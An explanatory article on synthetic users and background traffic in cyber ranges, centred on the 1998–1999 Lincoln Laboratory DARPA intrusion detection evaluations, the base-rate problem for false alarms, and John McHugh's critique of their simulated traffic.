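# Synthetic users and background traffic in emulated enterprise networks

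## Why does a test network need simulated people?

A synthetic user is software that performs the computer actions of an imagined person, such as browsing, sending email or editing documents. Researchers install synthetic users on emulated networks, which are private copies of networks that run real operating systems and services, usually on virtual machines (software imitations of whole computers). An emulated network kept for exercises, tests or training in attack and defense is called a cyber range. An emulated network can have mail servers, file servers and hundreds of working desktops but no staff, so synthetic users stand in for them.

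Simulated people create background traffic, the harmless network activity among which an attack takes place. Testers can capture this traffic as packets, the small blocks in which networks carry data. Simulated people's activity also adds entries to host logs, a computer's records of its logins, started programs and opened files.

Defenders use intrusion detection systems (IDSs), software that monitors network traffic or host logs and raises an alarm when it detects a possible attack. A signature detector is an IDS that looks for patterns of known attacks, so it tends to miss new ones. An anomaly detector is an IDS that models normal activity and raises an alarm when activity departs from that model. It can in principle catch a new attack, or an employee who abuses legitimate access, but a patient attacker may be able to gradually change what it classifies as normal.

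Since the late 1990s, laboratories have used emulated networks mainly to test intrusion detection systems (IDS). More recently, some have used them to test attackers, including AI intruders, which are AI models or agents that carry out a network attack in a test with little or no human help.

### The empty office

In an emulated office with 200 desktops and no synthetic users, any login in the host logs belongs to the attacker, because nobody works there. An IDS that raises an alarm at every login would catch the attacker with no false alarms. In a real office, the same rule would also raise a false alarm whenever an employee logged in.

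The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm. With no harmless events, it is zero divided by zero. Idle machines do produce some harmless activity, such as clock synchronization and update checks, but far less than a working office does. The detection rate, which is the share of malicious events that trigger an alarm, can still be calculated on a network with no users, but it doesn't mean much.

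The detection rate and the false alarm rate should be reported together because most detectors have a threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also sets off more alarms on harmless events. Researchers show this tradeoff with a ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every setting of the threshold. The curve runs from the corner where the detector never raises an alarm to the corner where it always does. A detector that guesses at random falls on the straight line between those corners, and a useful one lies above it. A test network without simulated people lacks the harmless activity needed to measure the false alarm rate, so researchers can't plot the curve.

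A lack of simulated users also causes problems when testing the intruder. Without their traffic, even a skilled intruder has no normal activity to blend into. This affects its stealth score, which is any measure of how well it avoided detection, such as the number of alarms it caused or the time until someone discovered it.

### Why a small false alarm rate is still too large

The harmless activity has to be plentiful as well as present, and some arithmetic shows why. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 harmless events and 10 malicious ones a day, and its IDS has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The IDS then raises 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones:

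share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Perfect detection would add only one true alarm a day, so only the false alarm rate makes a difference. That rate would have to fall to 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%, to limit false alarms to 10 a day. Even then, 10 of the day's 19 alarms would be false.

Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that when attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most of an intrusion detection system's alarms false. The base rate is the frequency of attacks among all events, and the fallacy is to judge an alarm without considering it. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen Unix workstations, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions a day that affect ten records each. If a system there caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms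 would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share to 58%. If the system still caught every intrusion but had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and the person on duty would soon stop checking them. Axelsson called these probabilities subjective, and they would differ at another site, but the conclusion holds as long as attacks are rare.

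A test network therefore has to generate a lot of traffic. To be about 95% confident that a false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester has to run roughly 300,000 independent harmless events past the detector without a single alarm. Making the events independent is the hard part, because a program that fetches the same web page 300,000 times tests the detector on only that page. Axelsson called it crucial that background traffic represent real traffic. He suspected that the background traffic in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 evaluation had varied too little between training and test to expose detectors that treat too narrow a range of traffic as normal. In 2003, Mell, Hu and colleagues wrote in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that they still saw no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test an IDS.

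### Four ways to supply harmless activity

Testers can replay recorded traffic by capturing packets on a working network, rewriting the addresses to suit the emulated network, and sending the packets out with their original timing. The replayed packets keep the sizes, headers and uneven gaps of real traffic, but they often lack contents because network operators remove those for privacy before sharing a recording. Replay adds almost nothing to host logs, because no mail program or browser on the emulated machines takes part in the recorded conversations.

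Plain replay doesn't react either. According to Adeleke (2020), in *Application Agnostic Network Traffic Modeling for Realistic Traffic Generation*, most replay tools keep sending even when the link between two machines is down, whereas a real connection would hold back. Looping a short recording also repeats the same events at fixed intervals. Adeleke, Bastin and Gurkan (2021) add that replay is much less useful on a network laid out differently from the original.

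A program can generate packets to fit a statistical description of traffic. The description can be as short as "150 megabits per second, all packets the same size", or it can be much more detailed. Swing, a generator from the late 2000s, measures from a traffic recording how many sessions each machine starts, how large its requests and the replies are, and how long the pauses last. It then draws new values at random from those measurements.

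The resulting packets match real ones in the features that the designer chose to model, but there is no reason to expect them to match in others. Early designers assumed that packets arrive independently, which makes traffic smoother as more machines share a link, but large measurements in the early 1990s showed that real traffic stays bursty. Timing is still a problem. Lu, Deng and colleagues write in *CascadeNet* (2026) that current methods produce accurate statistics but miss how network activity unfolds over time. Host logs may show little besides the generator itself running. Whether the traffic reacts to the network depends on how the generator sends it. A constant stream continues at the same rate when the network loses packets, while Swing sends its data through TCP, the protocol under most web and mail connections, which slows down.

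A script can run a complete session with a real server, such as logging in, listing some files, sending a message and logging out. Lincoln Laboratory scripted many of the sessions in its 1998 testbed. The packets carry meaningful contents, and the server's logs record real logins and requests. The client's logs contain less, because they show a script running where an office computer's logs would show a browser or a mail program. The script gets real replies and TCP adjusts the sending rate, but the script can handle only the problems its author anticipated. If the file server is down, a simple script fails or tries again instead of moving on to something else as a person would.

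Some simulated users are programs that operate the actual browser or word processor on a desktop machine, much as a person would with mouse and keyboard. LARIAT, Lincoln Laboratory's successor to the 1998 testbed, came to include users of this type. The browser opens its own parallel connections, looks up names and fetches the images on a page, so nobody has to model those packets. Hosts at both ends record logins, started programs and opened files in their logs. When the network slows down, the application responds as it would in an office, but the control software determines what the simulated person does next. Each active user needs a full desktop, and the control software can break when a window's layout changes. Adeleke also warns that a workload built from real applications still covers only a limited set of events.

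Testing an IDS that reads host logs requires one of the last two methods. Any of the four works for an IDS that reads only packets, and the easier ones are tempting.

### What researchers choose, and whether it matters

Adeleke's dissertation surveys which traffic generators networking researchers use. Adeleke searched over 7,000 networking papers from 2006 to 2018 for the names of 96 generators, then read the sentences around each match to separate real use from passing mention. Tools that send at a constant rate, or as fast as they can, were used much more often than others, and iperf2 ranked first. No generator that models its output on measured traffic made the top ten. The survey covers ACM and USENIX publications but not those of the IEEE, a large publisher in the field, and it concerns packets rather than host logs. A constant stream may also have been enough for many of the papers,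 since it is a sensible way to measure how much a link can carry.

An experiment on the DETER testbed, a shared facility for security research in California, shows how much the choice can change a result. Bartlett and Mirkovic, in *Expressing Different Traffic Models Using The LegoTG Framework* (2015), tested two programs, pathload and pathchirp, which send probe packets to estimate how much spare capacity a link has. These are not intrusion detectors, but they too have to pick out a signal amid other traffic. LegoTG is a toolkit for assembling background traffic from interchangeable parts, and Bartlett and Mirkovic used it to put four kinds on the same link:

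- a constant stream;
- traffic generated by Swing's method;
- traffic from their own model, TwoSew, which repeats each recorded exchange of data in order but sends it through live TCP;
- TwoSew traffic plus a plain replay of the packets that it leaves out.

The last three came from one minute of traffic recorded on a link between Japan and the United States. Both programs were nearly accurate at low and medium load with the constant stream. They were less accurate at every load with Swing's traffic, and slightly worse again with TwoSew's at the heaviest load. Pathload's overestimates appeared considerably smaller with the fourth mixture, which most closely resembled the original recording. Greater realism therefore didn't consistently make the task harder, and a researcher who used only one model would have reported a different result for pathload depending on which model it was. This was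 a demonstration with five trials per setting, so the exact sizes of the errors are weak evidence. It does support the view on the *LegoTG* project page of ISI, the University of Southern California institute behind the toolkit, that what counts as realistic depends on what the traffic is meant to test.

Hussain, Pradkin and Heidemann, in *Replay of Malicious Traffic in Network Testbeds*, come closer to intrusion detection, though they varied the attack and not the background. On the same testbed they replayed a real flood from 2002, in which about 140 machines had bombarded one victim with small packets. They compared it with two artificial floods at a constant rate, one from a single machine and one from ten. Counted by the second, all three look alike, at around 4,200 packets. Counted by the millisecond, they come apart:

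| Packets per millisecond | One constant source | Ten constant sources | Replayed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.11 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.77 | 2.46 | 4.78 |
| Average distance from the mean | 0.84 | 2.18 | 3.62 |

The single source sent four or five packets in 80% of milliseconds. The real attack mostly ran below its average rate, with bursts in between, even though Hussain and colleagues had picked it because its rate varied least among the attacks in their dataset. The evenness of the artificial floods is a simulation artifact, a regularity that comes from how a test was built and would not appear in a real network. Hussain and colleagues argue that an IDS would easily find the even flood and miss the real one.

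That is plausible, but they didn't run an IDS to check it. The number of machines may also explain part of the contrast, since the spread was larger with ten sources than with one and they didn't try an artificial flood from 140. The harmless traffic in their own experiment came from four scripted web clients that repeatedly requested the same 10-megabyte page.

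## How did Lincoln Laboratory simulate an Air Force base in 1998 and 1999?

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center near Boston, compared intrusion detection systems in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. It modeled the comparisons on DARPA's yearly evaluations of speech recognition, in which research groups work with shared data. Each group would receive the same packets and host logs, report where it saw attacks, and get a score. Researchers call the resulting datasets IDEVAL. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues write in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they knew of no earlier evaluation that tested many systems against a wide variety of attacks, measured false alarms on realistic traffic and produced data that others could share.

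### Why the team didn't use real traffic

The team needed data that mixed ordinary work with attacks, each reliably labeled, and that it could share with others. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends*, Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues describe three ways to get such data.

Lincoln Laboratory simulated a base rather than recording a real one while attacking a few of its machines. A recording would have contained real ordinary traffic, but no base director wants a test team attacking the network. Anyone who received the recordings could also have read private email and passwords and worked out the network's layout. Outsiders might already have been attacking the base. If the team had labeled such an attack as normal traffic, an IDS that caught it would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

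Lincoln Laboratory could instead have removed the private information from recorded traffic and inserted attacks into it. That would have meant going through every email, file transfer and web session, and changing every user name, address, file name and password. There was too much traffic to check by hand, so software would have done most of the checking and would probably have missed something private. The inserted attacks might also have differed from the surrounding traffic in ways unrelated to the attacks themselves (simulation artifacts). Any unknown attacks in the recording would have remained.

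The Lincoln Laboratory team built an emulated network and generated both the ordinary user activity and the attacks on it. This avoided privacy problems and made the labels reliable, because the team knew when it had attacked. Cunningham and colleagues also expected this approach to prevent artifacts, but later critics disputed that it did.

Lincoln Laboratory ran a sniffer, a program that records passing packets, on a local base to decide what the simulated traffic should look like, and noted which services people used and how much. *Results of the DARPA 1998 Offline Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Cunningham and colleagues, 1999) identifies the base as Hanscom and mentions four months of data from it, along with data from more than 50 other bases.

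### A few machines posing as thousands

A router divided the testbed into an inside, which represented a fictional base called Eyrie, and an outside, which represented the internet. The attacks most often targeted three real machines on the inside, which ran the Unix-type systems Linux, SunOS and Solaris. A gateway machine simulated hundreds of other PCs and workstations on the base. On the outside, one gateway simulated hundreds of workstations on many networks, and another simulated thousands of web servers.

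The gateways could appear to be many computers because a packet identifies its sender only by an IP address. The Air Force Research Laboratory had modified the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so that one machine could send and receive under many addresses. In the recorded packets, each address looks like a separate computer. These simulated computers had no host logs, because there were no real machines to produce them. In 1998 only the three victim machines could supply evidence from inside a computer, and only the Solaris one kept detailed audit records, which list events such as logins and started programs.

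The team put the sniffer just outside the router, at the entrance to the base. Every attack in 1998 came from outside, so each one left packets there. Participants received the packets, the Solaris audit records and nightly copies of the victims' disks. The team didn't include a firewall because it aimed to measure detection and not prevention. The testbed ran on weekdays from 8 a.m. until about 6 a.m. the next morning. In the remaining two hours, the team copied off the data, loaded the next day's traffic files and rebooted everything.

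### What the simulated users read, wrote and typed

Hundreds of synthetic users, which the Lincoln team called user automata, ran on this network. Some simulated secretaries who wrote and formatted memos, or programmers who wrote, compiled and tested programs. Others simulated managers who read and answered mail, or system administrators who installed software and repaired machines. Many more mostly sent mail and browsed the web.

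To create some of the simulated email, Lincoln Laboratory took roughly 10,000 real messages to and from computer professionals and filtered them through a 40,000-word dictionary to remove names and other private information. The team then counted how often each word followed each other word. A program can use these counts to write new messages, choosing each word based on the one before it. If, say, "meeting" followed "the" 2% of the time in the real messages, the program writes "meeting" after "the" 2% of the time. The new messages use words and word pairs about as often as the real ones do, but they make no sense. Other emails were real posts from public mailing lists. The team created the contents of transferred files in similar ways.

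The nonsense text was good enough for testing an IDS that counts suspicious words. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) explain in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that they set word frequencies to produce false alarm rates similar to those of ASIM, the Air Force's keyword-based system, in real use. That is a sensible check, but it only covers detectors that work roughly as ASIM did, and doesn't help with an IDS that looks at packet headers.

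The testbed had no internet connection, so the team saved pages from the real web and loaded them onto the outside web gateway. They collected the pages with a program they wrote, which visited thousands of sites popular with university and government staff. It visited the more popular sites more often and followed a random number of links at each. When a simulated user requested a page, the gateway answered as the original site.

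Much of the remaining work went through telnet, a service for logging in to a distant computer and typing commands. For each type of user, the team had a statistical profile of login times, session lengths, source and destination machines, and command frequencies. The team used a modified version of Expect, a scripting language for interactive programs, to turn each profile into a session. An Expect script waits for certain text and then types a reply, and the language includes a model of human typing to space out the keystrokes.

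Some jobs were too complicated to script, so human actors upgraded software, added accounts, changed passwords and ran graphical programs remotely. Real people also sent requests to a live system administrator, who answered them and cleaned up after attacks.

### A programmer's afternoon

The following session is invented but follows the published description. The software draws a start time of 1:10 p.m. and a length of three hours from the programmer profile. It assigns the programmer an outside workstation address and picks the Solaris victim as the destination. The script opens a telnet connection, waits for the login prompt and enters a name and password. It mistypes the password, as people on the real base sometimes did, and tries again.

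The Solaris machine checks the account and opens a real command line. The script changes to a directory, lists the files and opens a C program from a public-domain collection in the text editor vi. After some typing, the script saves the file, runs the compiler, looks something up in the Unix manual and starts the compiled program. It then sends an email and logs out later in the afternoon.

The sniffer records every keystroke and reply because telnet doesn't encrypt them. The Solaris audit records show a login, an editor and a compiler that really ran. The programmer's workstation has no records because it is only an address on a gateway. The profile makes programmers compile about as often as they should, but it doesn't give them a project to finish.

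### When things happened

For 1999, Lippmann and colleagues describe how they timed web browsing. Sessions started at random, independently of each other, at a rate λ(t) that depended on the time of day. The chance that one started in a short interval of length Δ was about λ(t) × Δ. The team chose the rates so that overall traffic in each 15-minute interval roughly matched the average from one week at a real base, with a peak in the middle of the working day. Each session covered between 1 and 50 pages, and the pauses between clicks followed an exponential distribution:

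probability that a pause lasts longer than t = e^(−t/m), where m is the average pause

With an average of 30 seconds, for instance, 37% of pauses last longer than 30 seconds and 5% last longer than 90.

Unlike the designers of early traffic generators, the Lincoln team assumed independence only for sessions and clicks, and let the operating systems' network software produce the packets. Still, traffic followed much the same curve each weekday, with much the same mix of services.

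Lippmann and colleagues list ten traits they matched to the base. Besides traffic levels and word frequencies, these include the identity of many websites, the use of Unix commands and the rate of mistyped passwords. Simulated traffic between the inside and outside networks totaled about 411 megabytes a day. That was low for a large company or university even then, but it was typical of the base in 1998 and small enough for other researchers to download.

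### Putting attacks among the work

Each attack took between a week and a month to prepare. The team got it working on the testbed, studied the traffic it caused, and sometimes wrote a stealthier version. They then automated the attack and wrote a procedure to verify that it had worked. Some scenarios followed transcripts of real intrusions at Air Force sites.

The team also made sure that normal users used the same services as the attacks. For example, some attacks caused traffic from X-windows, a system that displays a program's windows on another computer. Normal users generated X-windows traffic too, because otherwise an IDS could have caught those attacks by raising an alarm at any X-windows connection.

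The simulation may have included little X-windows traffic. Lippmann and colleagues chart one day of the 1998 training data, which had 4,341 web connections, 3,584 mail connections and 2 X-windows connections. An intrusion detection system that raised false alarms on both X-windows connections would still have had fewer than 10 false alarms that day, the level at which the team reported many of its results. Other days may have had more X-windows traffic.

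Background traffic can hide an attack, as it did with one called HTTP-tunnel. The attacker installs a program on the victim machine that visits what looks like an ordinary web server once a day. The attacker runs that server and hides commands in its replies. One visit a day is hard to notice among thousands of other web requests, and none of the three best systems detected the attack.

In 1999 the team built some attacks into the program that produced telnet sessions, so that a user could attack in the middle of ordinary work. The team also launched most attacks from one dedicated machine, which took on different IP addresses, and recorded all traffic to and from that machine. This made the attack packets easy to label, but it also meant that they came from a different machine than the background packets. The team had to pick out by hand any network traffic from attacks that were typed at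 a victim's own keyboard or that installed malicious software inside the base.

### The 1998 results

The six participating research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of training data with labeled attacks. They then scored each network session in two weeks of unlabeled test data, giving higher scores to sessions that seemed more likely to be attacks. The Lincoln Laboratory team drew the ROC curves by lowering a threshold through these scores and counting every normal session above it as a false alarm.

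An attack spread over several sessions counted as one attack. For break-ins, an IDS got full credit if it flagged any session that belonged to the attack. For scans and floods, which can involve thousands of packets, it got credit for the fraction of packets it flagged.

The test data contained 120 attacks and 660,049 normal sessions over ten days, so ten false alarms a day is a false alarm rate of about 0.015%. The results below are the best for each type of attack among systems that read packets, alone or with audit records. "Old" attacks had examples in the training data.

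| Attack class | What the attacker does | Old + new attacks in test | Best detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Scans machines for weak points | 14 + 3 | Almost 97%, at about 8 false alarms a day |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads a machine or service | 34 + 9 | 65%, with very few false alarms |
| User to root | Turns an ordinary account into full control | 27 + 11 | Roughly 60% to 70%, at under 4 false alarms a day |
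| Remote to local | Gets into a machine without an account | 5 + 17 | Under 35% |

The team then averaged the detection rates of the top two systems in each attack class at 10 false alarms a day. These systems detected between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, depending on the class. They did about as well on new probes and new user-to-root attacks, which resembled the old ones, but detected less than 25% of new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks.

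In their abstract, Lippmann and colleagues put it more mildly, writing that the best systems missed roughly half of the new attacks in these two classes, probably because they were counting types of attack rather than individual attacks. The top three systems all completely missed 9 of the 15 new types, including all four that the team had invented for the evaluation. Some of the samples were small, with only nine new denial-of-service attacks and five old remote-to-local ones, and the team estimated two standard deviations on its main curves at 12 to 18 percentage points.

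Where host logs existed, they helped a lot in detecting attacks. Two systems that applied handwritten rules to the Solaris machine's audit records found 77% and 91% of the 22 user-to-root attacks, with less than one false alarm a day. An anomaly detector found all 22, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day.

The best system overall caught about 75% of all attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. The testbed had 12 attacks a day, so if each detected attack counts as one alarm, about 9 alarms a day were real, or over 80% of the total. At a base with one attack a month, the same system would raise up to 60 false alarms for each attack, and only about 1% of its alarms would be real. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem again, and a test with many attacks hides it unless the tester reports false alarms per day, as Lincoln did.

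Published counts of the attack types in 1998 differ. Lippmann and colleagues give 38 in the abstract and 32 in the body of the same paper. Their conference slides also give 38, as the number of types in the two weeks of test data: 11 denial-of-service, 14 remote-to-local, 7 user-to-root and 6 probes. The 32 is meant to be the number of types in a table in the paper, but that table contains 35 different names and omits the port sweep, which the slides include. The slides name only 11 of their 14 remote-to-local types. So 38 is the better figure, although neither the table nor the slides name that many types.

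### What changed in 1999

More than 90 sites downloaded some or all of the 1998 data, and a processed subset was used in the KDD Cup 1999 data mining contest. The team focused the 1999 evaluation on new attacks because systems had detected them so poorly in 1998. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that the team added a Windows NT victim, a second sniffer inside the base, and attacks that started from inside. The team also provided two weeks of training data without attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal, and a third week with a few labeled attacks. The test again lasted two weeks.

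Eight sites entered 18 systems, and the team launched over 200 attacks of 58 types. The paper's tables list 56 of these types, and at least one of the other two, a stealthy scan called resetscan, appears only in the results. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* page, these systems processed recorded data in batches, while the Air Force Research Laboratory ran a separate real-time evaluation of systems delivered to it.

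The team also simplified the scoring by requiring each alarm to give only a time, a victim's address and a score. An alarm counted as a detection if it named the right machine during an attack, or within 60 seconds before or after. An alarm set off by harmless activity on that machine in that period could therefore count as a detection. When scoring a system, the team ignored attacks it wasn't designed to catch. Lippmann and colleagues call this scoring lenient.

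Even so, new attacks remained hard to detect. At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems in each class detected an average of 72% of old attacks in which the attacker made no effort to hide, and 19% of new attacks. All the systems completely missed the same 10 of the 58 attack types. Often the evidence was in the data, but the systems didn't examine the relevant service or had no rule to recognize the attack.

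In 1998 the systems detected stealthy attacks about as often as open ones, partly because the training data included examples of the same tricks. For 1999 the team redesigned most of the Unix user-to-root attacks to evade the previous year's packet-reading systems. Some attackers disguised their scripts by adding extra letters after every character, or filled the screen with meaningless text while the attack ran. Systems that read packets then did much worse on the stealthy versions, but those that read Solaris audit records still caught them.

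Most systems raised well under 10 false alarms a day in 1999. Lippmann and colleagues suspect the rates were this low because the traffic was low in volume and steady in its mix, and because the systems could be tuned on three weeks of training data. They warn that the rates could be used to compare systems with each other but might not hold at any real site. They planned to run a few of the best systems on live network traffic to find out.

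## What did the published record fail to show about the simulated traffic?

John McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) reviewed both evaluations and concluded that their false alarm results deserved little weight. McHugh, of Carnegie Mellon University, had attended some of the meetings where the Lincoln team presented its work. He called the project flawed in many respects, but also the only large-scale attempt he knew of to evaluate intrusion detectors objectively. His main complaint was that Lincoln Laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would behave the same way on its simulated traffic as on real traffic.

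### The case against the false alarm rates

A false alarm is an alert on harmless activity, and synthetic users produced almost all the harmless activity in the Lincoln data. The false-alarm rates in the evaluations therefore mainly measured how often detectors reacted to synthetic users. McHugh argued that before applying those rates to a real base, the evaluators had to show that the same detectors would raise similar false alarms on real traffic, and he found no sign that they had tried.

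The team said that its traffic resembled that of Air Force bases. The only measures of resemblance McHugh could find were the frequencies of Unix commands and of words and word pairs in email. These measures are not enough to establish the resemblance, because traffic can match a base on average and still lack whatever sets off a particular detector. For instance, a simulated programmer might run the compiler as often as a real one but never create a file with a suspicious word in its name.

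A direct test would be to run a detector with the same settings on a day of real traffic and a day of simulated traffic, and compare the false alarms. Lincoln could not distribute real traffic for privacy reasons, but the team already had a sniffer on a real base, so it could have run this test in private and published only the counts. Unknown attacks in the real traffic could still have inflated that day's false alarm count.

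If the simulation produces the wrong rates, its ranking of detectors may also be unreliable. McHugh quotes a warning about this from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in word spotting, the branch of speech recognition that searches recordings for particular words. Several of the Lincoln evaluators came from that field. Moshier found that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid because a different set of test recordings gave a different outcome. The results became stable only after the test collection had grown much larger.

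The same could happen with intrusion detectors. Suppose one detector raises false alarms mainly on odd words and another mainly on malformed packets. Simulated traffic with realistic words and no malformed packets would make the second look better, even if the first would do better on a real network.

### Light and clean traffic

McHugh also had specific reasons to doubt the traffic. He calculated average data rates for four days of the 1998 training data, two with small files and two with large ones, and compared them with figures from real networks.

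| Traffic | Average rate (kilobits a second) |
|---|---|
| Simulated base, lowest of the four days | 8.8 |
| Simulated base, highest of the four days | 51.4 |
| Portland State University, one building with about 100 workstations | about 500 |
| Portland State engineering school, about 1,000 workstations and servers | about 10,000 |

The simulated base supposedly had hundreds of workstations. Even if it had only 200, traffic on the busiest of the four days averaged about 0.26 kilobits a second per workstation, compared with 5 in the Portland State building.

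For the same mix of activity, false alarms should rise in proportion to traffic. McHugh estimated that on networks carrying megabits a second, the detectors might raise 10 to 100 times as many false alarms a day. A detector that raised 10 a day on the simulated base would raise 100 to 1,000. Lippmann and colleagues write that a system becomes too expensive to run when it raises more than hundreds of false alarms a day.

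Lincoln held that the real base had carried this little traffic. The 411 megabytes a day the team reported for 1999 average about 42 kilobits a second over a 22-hour day, which is within McHugh's range. If the team measured the base correctly, the simulation matched its traffic volume, but the false alarm counts apply to a small base and not to a busier network.

Real networks also carry a lot of harmless junk. McHugh cites Steven Bellovin and Vern Paxson, who observed storms of packets that close or reset connections, packets split into tiny fragments, and retransmitted data that differs from the original. Some badly written network software sends bursts that look just like a deliberate flood. Many of these packets are reasonable grounds for suspicion, so they are a likely source of false alarms, but McHugh found no indication that Lincoln had included them. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann report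 in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* that the team did split some normal sessions and some attacks into fragments in 1999. McHugh thought this didn't solve the problem, and fragments are only one kind of junk.

The background traffic apparently lacked harmless scans too. A scan checks which services a machine offers, and many sites ignore short ones because they are common and seldom lead to anything. If nearly every scan in the test data is an attack, a very sensitive scan detector can score well even though it would overwhelm the staff at a real site with false alarms.

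### Too few probes and too few targets

The 1998 training and test data together contained 114 user-to-root attacks, 34 remote-to-local attacks, 99 denial-of-service attacks and 64 probes. McHugh wrote that probes were by far the most common of these in practice, but they made up only about a fifth of the attacks in the data. He put the frequency at 3 to 4 attacks a day, but 311 attacks in nine five-day weeks is nearly 7 a day.

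Any overall detection rate depends on the mix of attack types in the test data. The best 1998 results were roughly 97% for probes, 65% for denial-of-service and user-to-root attacks, and at most 35% for remote-to-local attacks. With the mix in the 1998 test data, those rates give an overall figure of about 64%. If 90% of the attacks were probes and the other three classes shared the rest equally, the overall figure would be about 93%, with no improvement in any detector. According to McHugh, the Lincoln team played down the overall rate at a meeting in 1999, but DARPA wanted a single number for comparing systems.

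The attacks also concentrated on a few machines. McHugh counted the targets in a list of the test attacks from an MIT thesis by Kristopher Kendall, a member of the Lincoln team. Of these attacks, 45 targeted the Solaris machine, 28 the main Linux machine, 12 the SunOS machine, 10 a virtual Linux machine and 5 the router. The base's other simulated computers received only scans that needed no reply. A participant could have noticed this pattern in the training data and set its IDS to ignore all the other machines, which would have removed false alarms without improving the detection method. McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this, but he thought the 1998 rules allowed it.

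The network was also flat, with no internal subnetworks behind routers or firewalls. Lippmann and colleagues explain that this made the testbed easier to maintain and attacks easier to generate. It also helped detectors that track every open connection, because a few machines with little traffic are unlikely to exhaust a detector's memory.

### What the scoring rewarded

McHugh argued that the denominator of a false alarm rate should be the number of times the detector looks at harmless data and decides whether to raise an alarm. He called the question of what to count the unit of analysis problem. Lincoln counted sessions in 1998, but some detectors decide packet by packet, and others ignore whole classes of traffic.

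Suppose that a detector raises 10 false alarms in a day with 66,000 harmless sessions, roughly the average in the 1998 test. Suppose also that a session has 20 packets on average and that 1,000 of the sessions use telnet (both numbers are invented). The false alarm rate could be any of these:

- per session: 10 / 66,000 ≈ 0.015%
- per packet: 10 / 1,320,000 ≈ 0.0008%
- per telnet session, if the detector examines nothing else: 10 / 1,000 = 1%

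DARPA's goal was a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but McHugh wanted it to specify "0.1% of what". Depending on the unit, this detector either misses the goal by a factor of 10 or beats it by a factor of more than 100.

The 1998 rules also appeared to require detectors to score each session before seeing later ones. A detector that recognized an attack only at its last step couldn't mark the earlier sessions. This probably had little effect on scores for break-ins, since flagging any one session earned full credit. In 1999 Lincoln stopped using sessions and asked only for times and victims, so the false alarm rate had no denominator.

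McHugh also thought that ROC curves didn't suit most of these detectors. The curve, which comes from radar research during the Second World War, assumes an observer who compares how likely a reading is under noise alone with how likely it is when a signal is also present, and who can adjust the alarm threshold. A signature detector either finds its pattern or doesn't, so it has only one detection rate and one false alarm rate, which make a single point on the graph. The lines connecting this point to the corners represent settings the detector doesn't have.

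Before the 1999 test, the team asked participants for graded scores. Someone suggested that a detector that recognizes an attack in four steps could report 0.25 after the first step, 0.5 after the second, and so on. McHugh replied that this is like saying a detector for "abcd" recognizes "acbd" with 50% confidence, though he acknowledged that the order doesn't matter in some attacks. Lippmann and colleagues report that many participants still returned only zeros and ones in 1999.

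Graded scores make more sense for a detector that has learned how often a pattern indicates an attack, so the method favors detectors that participants can tune to a known mix of attacks and noise. In an invented example, a string appears in 30 attack sessions and 10 harmless ones in the training data, and the detector learns to score it at 0.75. This works well on test data with the same mix. On a real network with ten times the harmless traffic and a tenth of the attacks, the string would appear in 3 attack sessions and 100 harmless ones, so only about 3% of the matches would be attacks. McHugh argued that Lincoln hadn't shown that its mix was realistic, and that it might be impossible to get accurate training data for every site.

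In later graphs, Lincoln replaced the false alarm rate with the number of false alarms per day. This helps readers judge the workload and see the base-rate problem, but the number depends on traffic volume as well as the detector. If someone changed the timestamps to spread one day's packets over two days, the number of false alarms per day would halve. McHugh traced this type of graph to the 1970s and a speech recognition company called Verbex, whose military customer cared about how many alarms a person could handle. He said Lincoln should at least have labeled its graphs with the data rate.

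### How well the critique holds up

Most of McHugh's evidence consists of gaps in the public record. He relied on that record as far as possible because he expected other researchers to use the data long after the original team had moved on. *LARIAT*, by Rossey, Cunningham and colleagues, reported in 2002 that more than 160 sites had downloaded the datasets. However, McHugh's method can't show whether Lincoln skipped a check or made it without publishing it.

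Lincoln made one comparison close to what McHugh asked for, but only for keyword detectors. Lippmann and colleagues report that a system the Air Force used and the keyword-based reference system in the 1998 evaluation had similar false alarm rates. For the 1999 data, the team tuned the word frequencies to produce such a match, so that match was a calibration and not an independent test.

McHugh mainly examined the packets recorded at the edge of the network in 1998. He didn't study the Solaris audit records in detail, although detectors that read them had some of the best results. His general argument still applies to those records, since synthetic users produced much of the normal activity in them, but his points about data rates and malformed packets don't. His account of the 1999 evaluation was also partly out of date. He cites Lincoln's paper on it in one passage but writes in another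 that no publication yet describes the evaluation. That paper gives the daily traffic volume, which he hadn't found anywhere in the record.

McHugh conceded that the artificial setting might not matter. Many experiments use artificial settings, he wrote, but the experimenter has to show that the setting didn't affect the outcome, for example with a pilot study. He found no record of such a study and thought more funding might have made one possible.

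He accepted the finding that the detectors were poor at recognizing new attacks, because it hardly depends on the background traffic. A signature detector with no rule for an attack will miss it however busy the network is. The detection rates at 10 false alarms a day are less certain. If a detector raises more false alarms on real traffic, it needs a stricter threshold to stay within that limit, and it may then catch fewer attacks.

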